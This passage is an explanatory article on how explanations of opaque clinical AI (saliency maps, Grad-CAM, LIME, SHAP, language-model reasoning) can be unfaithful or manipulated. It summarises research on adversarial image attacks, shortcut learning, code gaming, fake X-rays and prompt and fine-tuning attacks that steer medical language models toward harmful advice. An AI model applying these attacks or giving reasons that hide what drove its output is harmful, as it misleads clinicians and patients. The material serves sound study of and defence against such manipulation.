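# How explanations of opaque clinical AI can be manipulated, and how to guard against it

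## Opaque medical models and the explanations attached to them

Medical AI systems estimate something about a patient, such as the chance of pneumonia or the risk of heart failure, from data such as a scan, an electrocardiogram or a health record. Some apply rules written by people, but many others learn their rules from large collections of past cases. The result is often an opaque model, meaning that people cannot read or state its decision rule even when they have all its parameters (the internal numbers that fix its behaviour). Developers therefore attach explanations to such systems. A radiologist may get a heat map laid over the scan, a ward doctor a ranked list of the measurements behind a risk score, and the user of a medical language model a few paragraphs of reasoning. These explanations seem to let doctors check a system they could not otherwise question. The check depends on the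 explanation being accurate, and an explanation can mislead by accident or because someone has falsified it.

### Why even the makers cannot read the model

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a chest X-ray classifier that makes a convenient example. The model takes a frontal X-ray, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and returns an estimated probability that the image shows pneumonia. A second version returns a probability for each of fourteen chest conditions. The network has 121 layers and is convolutional, which means that its layers slide small grids of weights across their input, multiplying and adding at each position and passing the results on. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones respond to combinations of those patterns.

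A training program, not a person, set the network's weights. The team started with a network already trained to classify everyday photographs and fed it about 98,600 X-rays, sixteen at a time. After each batch, the program measured how far the network's probabilities were from the labels and adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the error. The labels came from software that had extracted disease names from written radiology reports, so strictly speaking, the network learned which images tend to accompany a report of pneumonia.

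A network of this design has about 7 million parameters, the figure that *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021) gives for another 121-layer chest X-ray model. Anyone with the model file can read them all. But no single parameter represents anything a doctor would recognise, such as an enlarged heart, and the model's output depends on all of them together.

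Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three things that people may mean when they call a model transparent. A person might be able to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Each input, weight and step might have a meaning that can be put into words. Or the training procedure might come with guarantees, such as a proof that it settles on a single solution. CheXNet meets none of these standards, even for the people who built it. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished opacity due to corporate or state secrecy, opacity due to a reader's lack of technical training, and opacity that arises from machine-learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they work. Disclosure can remedy the first kind, and technical training can remedy the second. CheXNet's opacity is of the third kind, because its team had both the model file and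 the technical training but still could not have written down the rule the model follows.

Hospitals could in principle use only models that people can read. Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, count decision trees and linear and logistic regression among these, but say that such models often predict less well on complex data, so the field has shifted towards explaining complex models instead. Lipton doubts that simple models are always easier to read, since a very deep tree or a linear model with a huge number of inputs may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. It is also hard to imagine a short, readable rule for a scan, which has some 50,000 pixels even after shrinking.

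### How the explanations are made

CheXNet accompanies its probability with a heat map, which colours the parts of the X-ray that counted most towards the diagnosis. The map shows where those parts are, but not what in them mattered. In one published example, the patient has a collapsed lung and a chest tube, the usual treatment. A radiologist wrote in the caption that the model detects the abnormal lung, but a patch of colour over that side of the chest would be just as compatible with a model that had learned to detect tubes.

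The heat map is a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account of a model's output that a separate method or the model itself produces afterward. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes showing how a model functions from showing how it behaved in a given case, and post-hoc methods do the latter. Lipton compares post-hoc explanations to the reasons people give for their own decisions, which can be informative even though they reveal nothing about how the brain works. Most of the methods available in medicine are feature attributions, which score each input feature, such as a pixel or a blood value, by its influence on the output. A saliency map is a heat map of these scores for an image or signal.

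The gradient saliency map goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. If a model were linear, its score for a disease would be a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the size of each weight would show how much that pixel mattered. A deep network is far from linear, but in the close neighbourhood of any one image a linear function approximates it, and calculus supplies the weights. Write $S_c(I)$ for the score that the network gives to condition $c$ on image $I$, before it turns the score into a probability. For a particular greyscale image $I_0$, the saliency of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

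$$M_{ij} = \left| \frac{\partial S_c(I_0)}{\partial I_{ij}} \right|$$

A saliency map shows how fast the model's score changes, up or down, when one pixel changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would shift the score most. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole map. The map measures each pixel's slope, which can differ greatly from its contribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model with one feature, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. At $x = 1$, the feature has raised the output from 0 to about 0.993, but the curve has flattened to a slope of about 0.034, so saliency would rate the feature as nearly irrelevant.

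Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts further inside the network, at the last convolutional layer. This layer produces a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that each record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the disease score with respect to every cell of a feature map and averages these gradients to get one weight for the map. It then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero, so that only regions that raise the score remain. Finally, it enlarges the result to the size of the scan. In VGG, a common image network, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224-pixel image, and the smooth contours of the finished picture come from interpolation. CheXNet used its forerunner, class activation mapping, which takes its weights directly from the network's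 final layer and therefore works only with certain architectures.

LIME does not need access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by greying out patches of a scan or replacing entries in a record, and runs each copy through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The doctor is shown the coefficients of this sum as the explanation. The sum is in effect a small model that imitates the opaque one for inputs close to a single patient's data, and its coefficients depend on how LIME alters the copies and which of them it treats as close.

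SHAP also queries the model on altered copies, but its scoring rule comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing a joint payoff among the players in a cooperative game. The players are the features, and the payoff is the gap between the model's output for this patient and for a reference patient. If the patient's real values replace the reference values one at a time, each replacement can change the output. A feature's SHAP value is the average change from replacing its value, taken over all possible orders, and the values of all features add up exactly to the gap. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ combinations to try, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so the software usually samples combinations and estimates the rest.

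The choice of reference has a large effect on the answer, as another example adapted from Sarpong and Commey shows. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a patient has both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise, and the patient has both. Fever and cough each get half the credit if the reference patient has neither, but cough gets all of it if the reference patient has fever but no cough. Both answers are correct for the comparison used, even though the model and the patient are the same. Another problem is that many of the altered copies describe patients who could not exist, such as an adult with a newborn's weight. These copies lie off the data manifold, the small part of all possible inputs where real patient data lie, and the training data do not constrain the model's outputs there.

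When a language model is asked for a diagnosis with written reasons, it produces both by the same process. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how probable each possible next token is, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. If the diagnosis comes first, the model continues with words that are likely to follow it. If the reasons come first, they become part of the input from which the model computes the diagnosis, so they can influence it. In either order, the procedure does not ensure that the written reasons list the factors the computation actually depended on.

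These methods require different levels of access to the model. Saliency maps and Grad-CAM use gradients, which depend on the model's weights, so they need white-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters. LIME and the general version of SHAP need only black-box access because they work by sending inputs and collecting outputs. The same terms describe the access an auditor or attacker has. In a discussion of privacy, Alkan and colleagues note that an attacker can learn about a model from its architecture, weights or training data, or just from its outputs. White-box access sometimes requires only a download. *TorchXRayVision* (2021) presents a software library that automatically downloads trained chest X-ray models from a public site, including several 121-layer networks of the same type as CheXNet. Having the weights lets a person compute gradients but doesn't make the model any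 less opaque.

### Four properties of an explanation

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what drove the model's output. People easily confuse the two, and a hypothetical case shows how they can differ.

Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, using a portable machine that prints a small marker in the corner of each image. A classifier trained on these images could learn to raise its pneumonia score whenever the marker appears. The marker would be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection to the disease. Suppose the classifier then gives a scan a score of 0.9 because of the marker, and the scan also shows a faint shadow from an old scar at the base of the left lung. A heat map that highlights the shadow would be plausible, since a radiologist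 would have looked there too, but unfaithful, since the shadow did not affect the score. A map that highlights the corner would be implausible but faithful, and more useful because any radiologist knows that a printed marker is not a sign of pneumonia.

Heat maps are commonly graded by comparing them with outlines that experts have drawn around the disease. Sarpong and Commey object that this confuses plausibility with faithfulness, because the overlap can be perfect even when the model relies on something outside the outline. No one has a record of the true influences on the model's output to compare with, so evidence of faithfulness is always indirect.

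The other two properties concern how an explanation responds when the input changes. Stability means that the explanation stays the same when a small input change leaves the prediction unchanged. If a slightly brighter exposure of the same chest still gets 0.9, it should get the same map. Sensitivity means that the explanation changes when the prediction changes. An explanation needs both, since a method that coloured the same patch on every scan would be perfectly stable but would give a doctor no information. (Sensitivity also has other meanings. For a diagnostic test, it is the share of ill patients that the test detects. Sarpong and Commey's "max-sensitivity" measures instability, as the largest shift in an explanation that a small input change can cause.) A tester can check both properties by running pairs of inputs. Passing doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, because a method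 that always coloured the most abnormal-looking tissue, more strongly as the score rose, might do well on both counts whatever the model relied on.

### The safeguard argument

Lipton argues that if trust is just confidence in good performance, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretability has no purpose. But he also observes that it matters which cases a model gets wrong. If it errs on cases that people judge correctly, human supervision may always keep some advantage. A supervisor then needs a way to tell which outputs to doubt.

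Explanations look like that way. Alkan and colleagues imagine an 85-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 32, whom a system labels "at risk" with a recommendation to medicate. The label alone, they argue, may not be enough for a doctor to act on. A list of the features that mattered would let the doctor compare the model's decision with clinical knowledge. From here it is a short step to the claim that explanations let clinicians catch the errors of an opaque model. This is the safeguard argument, and it needs four premises:

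1. The explanation reports what drove the output.
2. It still does so when someone alters the input.
3. It still does so when an interested party built or changed the model.
4. The clinician can tell from the explanation that the output is wrong, and acts on that.

If premise 1 is false, the radiologist in the marker example inspects the shadow, finds it a reasonable ground for suspicion, and approves an output that the model based on the marker. The explanation then does harm because it leaves the radiologist more confident than the number alone would justify.

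Premise 2 is needed because premise 1 might hold for every ordinary scan and still be little guide to a scan that somebody has edited to change the prediction, the heat map or both. Premise 3 covers manipulation by whoever shapes the model, such as a vendor, who may never see the patient, whereas someone who edits a scan may never touch the model. An explanation method uses the model in its calculation, so whoever controls the model can influence every explanation. A hospital that has tested the method on an honestly built model has therefore learned little about how the method behaves on a model whose developer wanted the explanations to look reassuring.

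Premise 4 depends on how people behave, so better mathematics can't guarantee it. A faithful heat map that highlights the corner marker doesn't help if the radiologist reads only the number or mistakes the highlight for a glitch. Even a doctor who notices the problem may sign off anyway because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. A faithful explanation can also be too coarse to reveal the problem. If CheXNet had in fact responded to the chest tube, a faithful heat map would have highlighted the side of the chest that contained both the tube and the collapsed lung, and the radiologist would have had no reason to disagree with it.

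## Who gains from gaming a medical model, and how opacity helps them

Explanations can serve as a safeguard only if they stay accurate when someone alters the input or shapes the model, and many people in health care have reasons to do both. A model's output can determine whether a surgeon operates, whether an insurer pays and whether a drug trial counts as a success. Gaming a model means changing its input to get a desired decision without changing the medical facts it is supposed to measure.

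Opacity makes a model easier to game, though gaming doesn't require it. Long before neural networks came into medicine, doctors and hospitals gamed payment rules that anyone could read. But an opaque model may respond to a cue that has no connection with disease, and it is hard to tell from its errors whether someone caused them. People harmed by its decisions also can't challenge the reasons for them, because nobody can state those reasons.

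### Shortcuts that anyone can supply

The marker in the corner of the hypothetical X-ray has a close counterpart in real research. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published models that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model with a 121-layer network of CheXNet's type. Like the earlier groups, they took their positive and negative images from different places. The positives came from a collection of 408 X-rays from figures in scientific papers and other web sources, and the negatives from about 112,000 X-rays from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore separated the positives from the negatives. The model did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays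 from Spanish hospitals.

The team got its first hints from saliency maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted image edges, the diaphragm and the laterality markers (the small letters that show which side of the patient is which). To test whether the model used the markers, the team swapped them between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, a roughly millionfold increase in the odds, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Because these figures come from a single pair of images, they prove that the model used the markers but are weak evidence of how much it used them on average.

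*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021, and the Allen School (2021), the team's own department at the University of Washington, warned that such shortcuts could lead to diagnostic errors in clinics. Better data help somewhat. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in one widely available COVID-19 dataset, but not in three that medical professionals had curated. But such a test detects only the shortcuts it was designed to detect. When DeGrave and colleagues trained models on positive and negative cases from the same Spanish region, performance still dropped elsewhere. They warned that testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut, because some cues, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, carry over between hospitals.

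A radiologist can see a printed letter, but Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied a cue that remained after most of its visible traces were removed. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. It can show blood oxygenation, for example. The team had images of 295 people, 153 of them with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. Each person was scanned on one of two machines of the same commercial model.

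Even after the team corrected the images for known machine faults, a network could identify which machine had made them. Its performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The network scored 1.0 on whole images and 0.98 on patches three millimetres square, each about one per cent of the picture. Recognising the disease was much harder, with an AUROC of about 0.77.

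Bender and colleagues then varied how strongly the machine used was correlated with disease in the training data. With no correlation, the disease classifier treated images from both machines alike. At a correlation of magnitude 0.5, the share of healthy people it correctly identified as healthy differed by 50 percentage points between the machines, and at a perfect correlation it relied on the machine alone. The machines were different versions of the same model, which may explain part of the effect. The study involved no attempt at deception, but if a hospital used such a classifier, whoever chose the machine could shift the diagnosis without editing the image.

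### Tampering that passes for error

An auditor can work through a readable rule to find which input led to a strange result. With an opaque model, the auditor can only compare the output with an independent reading of the scan. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, showed how much this helps an attacker hide tampering. They trained three classifiers on public images to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. They then made adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err. One method computes a change to every pixel that is too faint for a person to notice.

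The classifiers were right on 91.0 per cent of unaltered eye images, 94.9 per cent of chest images and 87.6 per cent of skin images. With white-box access, the attack reduced all three figures to zero. A black-box version, which computed the changes on a separately trained model of the same design, reduced them to 0.01, 15.1 and 37.9 per cent. The classifiers' average confidence on these images stayed above 90 per cent, so a reviewer who checked only low-confidence outputs would have missed most of the errors.

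A second doctor may not catch the tampering either. Specialists often disagree about scans, and Finlayson and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose borderline cases, where the true diagnosis is hard to establish and even expert reviewers would struggle to detect an altered image. The melanoma classifier already got about one in eight unaltered images wrong, so a few extra errors among doubtful moles would look like its usual mistakes.

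Opacity also makes a decision harder to appeal. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for an operation because a model scored the patient too low. The patient can bring a second opinion to show that the answer is wrong, but cannot dispute how an opaque model reached it. With a readable rule, the patient could also argue that an input was wrong or was given too much weight. An unfaithful explanation makes the appeal harder still, because the patient may spend it rebutting a reason that played no part in the decision.

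### What each party can touch

Most people who stand to gain from gaming a medical model handle its inputs as part of their normal work, so few of them need to break into a computer system.

| Party | What it can change | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Answers to questions, effort in tests, documents and images from elsewhere | Treatment, sick pay, compensation |
| Doctor or hospital | Scans, notes, diagnosis codes, choice of machine | Payment, approval for a procedure |
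| Insurer | Payment rules, thresholds, images and claims that pass through its systems | Fewer or smaller payments |
| Company running a drug trial | Trial images before the model grades them | Approval of its drug |
| Vendor | Training data, the model, its explanations, hidden instructions | Sales, favourable test results, promotion of a product |
| Insider | Stored images and records, sometimes the model | A bribe, revenge, concealment of a mistake |
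| Outside intruder | Whatever a network breach exposes | Ransom, fraud, disruption |

The vendor can manipulate the most, since it can shape both the model's outputs and its explanations. Whoever writes a chatbot's hidden instructions has similar power. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes laboratory experiments on 1,200 patient notes that tried to make models discourage COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe one particular painkiller more often, and order long lists of unnecessary tests. The painkiller's maker might pay for the second attack, and a company that sells the tests might pay for the third.

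Finlayson and colleagues based their warning on the money at stake. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and they cite an estimate that fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Payment often depends on diagnosis codes, and insurers may demand particular tests as proof before they pay. They thought it "seemingly inevitable" that insurers would require an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses. Anyone who could secretly influence the algorithm would then influence where billions of dollars went.

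In their examples, each party has a motive. A Florida dermatologist went to prison for performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. If an insurer required a classifier to confirm each case, such a doctor could add invisible noise to photographs of borderline moles to get that confirmation. An insurer obliged to cover eye surgery after a positive result could add noise to mildly positive images to make the results negative. A drug company could alter chest scans to guarantee a good result on tumour size. An eye doctor could fix a specially designed patch to the camera lens, so that the model classified every photograph as positive without any edited file on the hospital's computers.

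An insurer could catch a doctor who submitted another patient's scan, because bodies are nearly as individual as fingerprints, but a slightly altered scan of the right patient would still match. Many medical models start from the same few network designs, so an attack on one is more likely to work on another. Hospitals also replace software slowly. In 2013, most still used a 1978 edition of the disease codes, although its successor had come out in 1990. The team expected security holes in medical software to persist for years for the same reason.

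### Gaming a score through its cheapest input

A short calculation shows what a gamer looks for. Suppose a model approves an expensive treatment when a patient's score reaches 0.5, and computes the score as

$$\text{score} = 0.6 \times \text{severity} + 0.4 \times \text{coded comorbidity}$$

Both inputs run from 0 to 1. Severity comes from a laboratory test. Comorbidity, the patient's other illnesses, comes from codes that the hospital enters. A patient with severity 0.5 and coded comorbidity 0.3 scores $0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42$, and the model refuses. If the hospital raises the coded value to 0.6, the score becomes $0.30 + 0.24 = 0.54$ and the model approves, although the patient's health has not changed.

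The hospital could have stopped at 0.5, which just reaches the threshold. To get the same approval through severity, it would have had to raise the test result to about 0.63. Severity carries more weight, but falsifying a laboratory result is probably harder and riskier than adding a code.

The higher code may be accurate, however, if the patient had the extra illness all along and the hospital failed to record it. In that case 0.42 was the mistake and 0.54 is correct. The model gets the same numbers either way, so an auditor needs evidence about the patient from outside the model's inputs to tell gaming from correction. The auditor at least knows which entry to check here, whereas that would be unclear in an opaque model with thousands of inputs.

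### The dispute over AI and billing

Since 2018, the best-documented struggle over money has involved billing codes rather than medical images. Upcoding, or choosing codes for their price rather than their accuracy, is older than current tools. Federal inspectors found that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, received almost 20 per cent more bills for hospital stays at the highest severity level in 2019 than in 2014, according to HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*. The inspectors considered such stays vulnerable to upcoding, which does not prove that it occurred. Finlayson and colleagues had already suggested that upcoding is arguably an adversarial attack on payment algorithms. They also foresaw combinations of individually truthful codes that together bring in unusually high payments.

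Insurers and hospitals now argue about something close to that second possibility. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, which supports the bill. Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI-enabled scribing* examined visits at six large health systems from 2018 to 2024. The share of visits billed as high intensity rose by roughly 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established ones. HFMA, the hospital finance managers' association, reports that Trilliant, a market-intelligence company, chose the six because they had publicly announced that they used AI scribes. The coding rules also changed in 2021, during the period studied. Level Playing Field's *Resource brief · NC Senate Health Care Committee*, an unsigned advocacy page, acknowledges that the change deliberately allowed higher codes for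 well-documented complex decisions. The rise therefore can't be attributed to scribes alone.

It also does not show that anyone cheated. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, Trilliant researcher Oakes suggests that doctors used to bill too little, perhaps because their notes were incomplete or because they feared prosecution for false claims. A University of California, San Francisco study of 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians, summarised by DHInsights, found a more modest effect. Physicians with AI scribes billed more, with the increase worth about $3,044 per physician a year, and insurers did not reject more of their claims. They also saw slightly more patients, which accounts for some of the difference. DHInsights adds that scribe vendors increasingly promise doctors revenue rather than the time savings they once advertised.

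Insurers read the trend differently. *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* (Gale, 2026) reports that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of insurers, links AI-assisted coding to higher spending on hospital stays. The association wants to "identify upcoding trends" and set clear expectations for hospitals that use AI, according to ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement*. One of its examples was a diagnosis of anaemia after childbirth in women who had no transfusion. HFMA quotes the reply that doctors often treat anaemia with iron or observation, so a missing transfusion does not disprove the diagnosis. Axios describes a working group in which both sides agreed that coding had become more intensive, especially in 2025, but good data for that year did not yet exist.

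Some insurers have acted anyway. HCC Buddy, citing a policy brief in *npj Digital Medicine*, reports that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically cutting many claims for complex visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses some commercial insurers of relying on unsubstantiated allegations of upcoding. The association represents hospitals, which lose money from such cuts, just as Blue Cross Blue Shield represents the insurers that pay the bills. A doctor facing an automatic cut has the appeal problem described above, but the cause may simply be that the insurer keeps a readable rule secret, which disclosure would fix.

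Finlayson and colleagues were therefore largely right about the incentives, but their prediction that cheats would alter images to get past an insurer's classifier has much less support. Codes are probably easier to manipulate, because changing one requires no knowledge of neural networks and the hospital can defend the change as better record-keeping.

### Whether explanations help the gamer

If the model in the calculation came with a list of important features, the hospital would learn that comorbidity codes count. This is a common argument for keeping explanations secret. Researchers in strategic classification, the study of decision rules whose subjects adapt to them, start from the choice that such a subject faces. A person or institution with true features $x$ presents features $x'$ so as to maximise

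$$v \, f(x') - c(x, x')$$

where $f$ is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, $v$ is the value of approval and $c$ is the cost of the change, including the risk of getting caught. Gaming pays when $v$ exceeds the cost of reaching the threshold. An explanation helps the gamer find the cheapest way there.

Some explanations reveal more than others to someone gaming the model. Relative to a reference patient with zero on both inputs, SHAP would attribute 0.30 to severity and 0.12 to comorbidity, ranking severity first even though changing the comorbidity codes is the easier way to get approval. A statement that the model would have approved at a coded comorbidity of 0.5 would give the gamer an exact target.

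However, secrecy offers less protection than it seems to. If the hospital can see scores, it can compare two records that differ only in their codes. The score rises by 0.12 when the code rises by 0.3, so the weight must be $0.12 / 0.3 = 0.4$. Even if it sees only approvals and refusals, a billing department with thousands of claims can work out roughly where the threshold lies, while a patient with one application can't. Keeping the explanation secret therefore hurts the patient more than the hospital, which is better able to game the model.

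Explanations can also lead to real improvement, which research on strategic classification distinguishes from gaming. Suppose a model predicts heart disease partly from blood pressure and smoking. A patient who learns this and stops smoking lowers his score and improves his heart health, while one who only tells the clinic he has stopped just lowers his score. A change is an improvement only if the feature affects the patient's health and the person changes the feature itself, not just the record of it. Explaining a model that depends on diagnosis codes invites more gaming than explaining one that depends on measurements a hospital cannot easily falsify.

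The designer can respond to gaming by making the rule stricter, but that harms honest people. If the threshold in the calculation rises to 0.55, a patient with severity 0.5 and a true comorbidity of 0.6 scores 0.54 and loses a treatment that the old rule would have approved. Automatic cuts to complex claims can likewise penalize doctors who code accurately.

Whether exposing a shortcut helps developers or people gaming the model depends largely on timing. A developer could use the maps that led DeGrave and colleagues to the laterality markers to decide what to remove from the training images. If the model were already in use, someone trying to game it could use the same maps to decide what to add to an image. This risk is a good reason to look for shortcuts before release, but a poor reason to avoid looking altogether.

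### Fabricated scans and the record of real attacks

Someone gaming a medical model may no longer need a real scan to alter. Tordjman (2026) led a study in *Radiology* that tested whether 17 radiologists from six countries could recognise synthetic X-rays. Half of the 264 images were real. ChatGPT had generated 77 of the fakes, showing various parts of the body, and RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator, had produced the other 55. The radiologists first assessed the ChatGPT set without knowing its purpose, and only seven noticed that it contained AI-generated images. Once they knew, they classified 75 per cent of that set correctly and 70 per cent of the chest set. None of the four multimodal language models given the same task identified every fake. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a release from the journal's publisher, adds that experienced radiologists did no better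 than junior ones.

Spotting fakes would be harder in a hospital, where few scans are fake. Suppose one image in a thousand is fake, and a reader judges real and fake images correctly 75 per cent of the time. The reader would wrongly flag about 333 real images for every fake one caught, and would soon stop taking the flags seriously. The study tested only whether readers could spot fakes, not whether a fake would mislead a diagnostic model.

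RSNA's release mentions lawsuits over invented fractures and hackers who plant images in hospital records, but only as risks. Finlayson and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves and called their fraud scenarios hypothetical. None of these works documents an attack on a clinical model in use. The real events are older kinds of fraud, such as the dermatologist's, and a billing dispute in which nobody has shown how much of the increase is due to gaming. The lack of a documented attack is only weakly reassuring, since a hospital would probably record a successful attack on a borderline scan as a misdiagnosis.

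## How explanations fail when nobody is attacking them

The safeguard argument assumes that an explanation shows what drove the model's output. If that is false for ordinary scans, an explanation can mislead a doctor without any attack. Manipulation also becomes easier when the explanation depends less on the model. If a heat map would look much the same whatever the model had learned, a vendor could replace the model with a worse one and the heat map would still look reassuring, with no further effort from the vendor.

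### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simple test of whether a saliency map depends on what the network learned. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew the map again for the same image. Randomizing the weights removes what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change substantially. For instance, the gradient map of a linear model consists of its weights, so new weights give a new map.

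The team scrambled all the weights block by block, starting from the output layer, and also scrambled single layers while leaving the rest intact. Their largest network, Inception v3, classifies everyday photographs and took 17 steps to scramble completely. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient map that discards negative values at each layer while passing back through the network, showed no change however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also showed no change. A hospital that relied on either of these two methods could not have used the maps to tell that trained network from a scrambled one.

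Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. This method averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. The outline of a bird was still visible in its maps after several blocks had become random, although the map no longer agreed with the original about which pixels counted for the prediction and which against. The multiplication explains why. Each pixel's score is roughly

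$$x_{ij} \times \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

and where the image is black, $x_{ij}$ is zero and so is the score, whatever the gradient. A bright object on a dark background therefore reappears in the map even if the gradients are noise.

Guided Backpropagation maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues worked out a likely reason from a network with a single convolutional layer. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but different at an edge, so edges stand out. A chest X-ray is full of edges, such as the ribs and the border of the heart, so a map that traced them would look anatomical to a radiologist.

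In a companion test, the team randomly shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. The team argued that an explanation that stays the same when diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random cannot be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

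Passing the test proves little, since a method that output random noise computed from the weights would pass too. Failing it may also prove less than it first seemed to. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The result therefore depends on the images and the task and, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), on how the tester draws the random weights.

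### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, brought the scrambling test to radiology and added three others. They applied eight saliency methods to networks trained on two public sets of chest X-rays, 10,675 images for collapsed lung and 14,863 for pneumonia. They measured how well each map located the disease, whether it changed when they randomized the network's weights, whether two separately trained networks of the same design gave similar maps, and whether networks of different designs did. Every method failed at least one of the four tests.

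For location, they compared the maps with experts' outlines or boxes, using a score that is 1 when a map ranks every pixel inside the marked area above every pixel outside it. The eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224 for collapsed lung, against 0.404 for a network trained specifically to draw outlines. For pneumonia, the methods scored between 0.160 and 0.519, against 0.596. A single picture used for every patient, the average of all the experts' outlines in the development data, scored 0.142 for collapsed lung and 0.465 for pneumonia without using any model. Only one method, XRAI, scored significantly higher than this picture on both datasets.

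XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients by adding whole regions at a time, was the best method at finding disease. But it failed the scrambling test on both datasets, so it was among the methods least responsive to what the network had learned. For two of the smoothed gradient methods, maps from a fully scrambled network matched the pneumonia boxes better than maps from the trained network did.

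The scrambling results partly contradict the earlier ones:

| Method | Adebayo and colleagues, photographs | Arun and colleagues, collapsed lung | Arun and colleagues, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Fails | Passes |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Fails | Fails |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Passes | Passes |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change | Passes | Passes |
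| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | Passes | Passes |

Part of the reason may be how Arun and colleagues set the threshold for passing. A method passed if its map from the scrambled network resembled its original map less than the maps of two random patients resembled each other. Chest X-rays look alike, so a method that traces edges may draw similar maps for different patients, which would make the threshold easy to meet. Grad-CAM is the only method in the table with no failures.

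The two tests of agreement between networks are harder to interpret, because two networks can reach the same accuracy using different cues, and faithful maps of them should then differ. For collapsed lung, similarity between the maps of two separately trained networks ranged from 0.176 to 0.643, where 1 means identical. That is poor agreement if the networks use the same cues.

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings, and three others drew their own, which showed how far experts agree. All seven methods did significantly worse than these three radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the reference was on average 24.0 per cent below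 the radiologists', and its brightest point fell inside the reference outline 29.4 per cent less often.

The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2 per cent, and was generally wider for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, which is unsurprising given Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Grad-CAM overlapped the reference better than the radiologists did on two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material).

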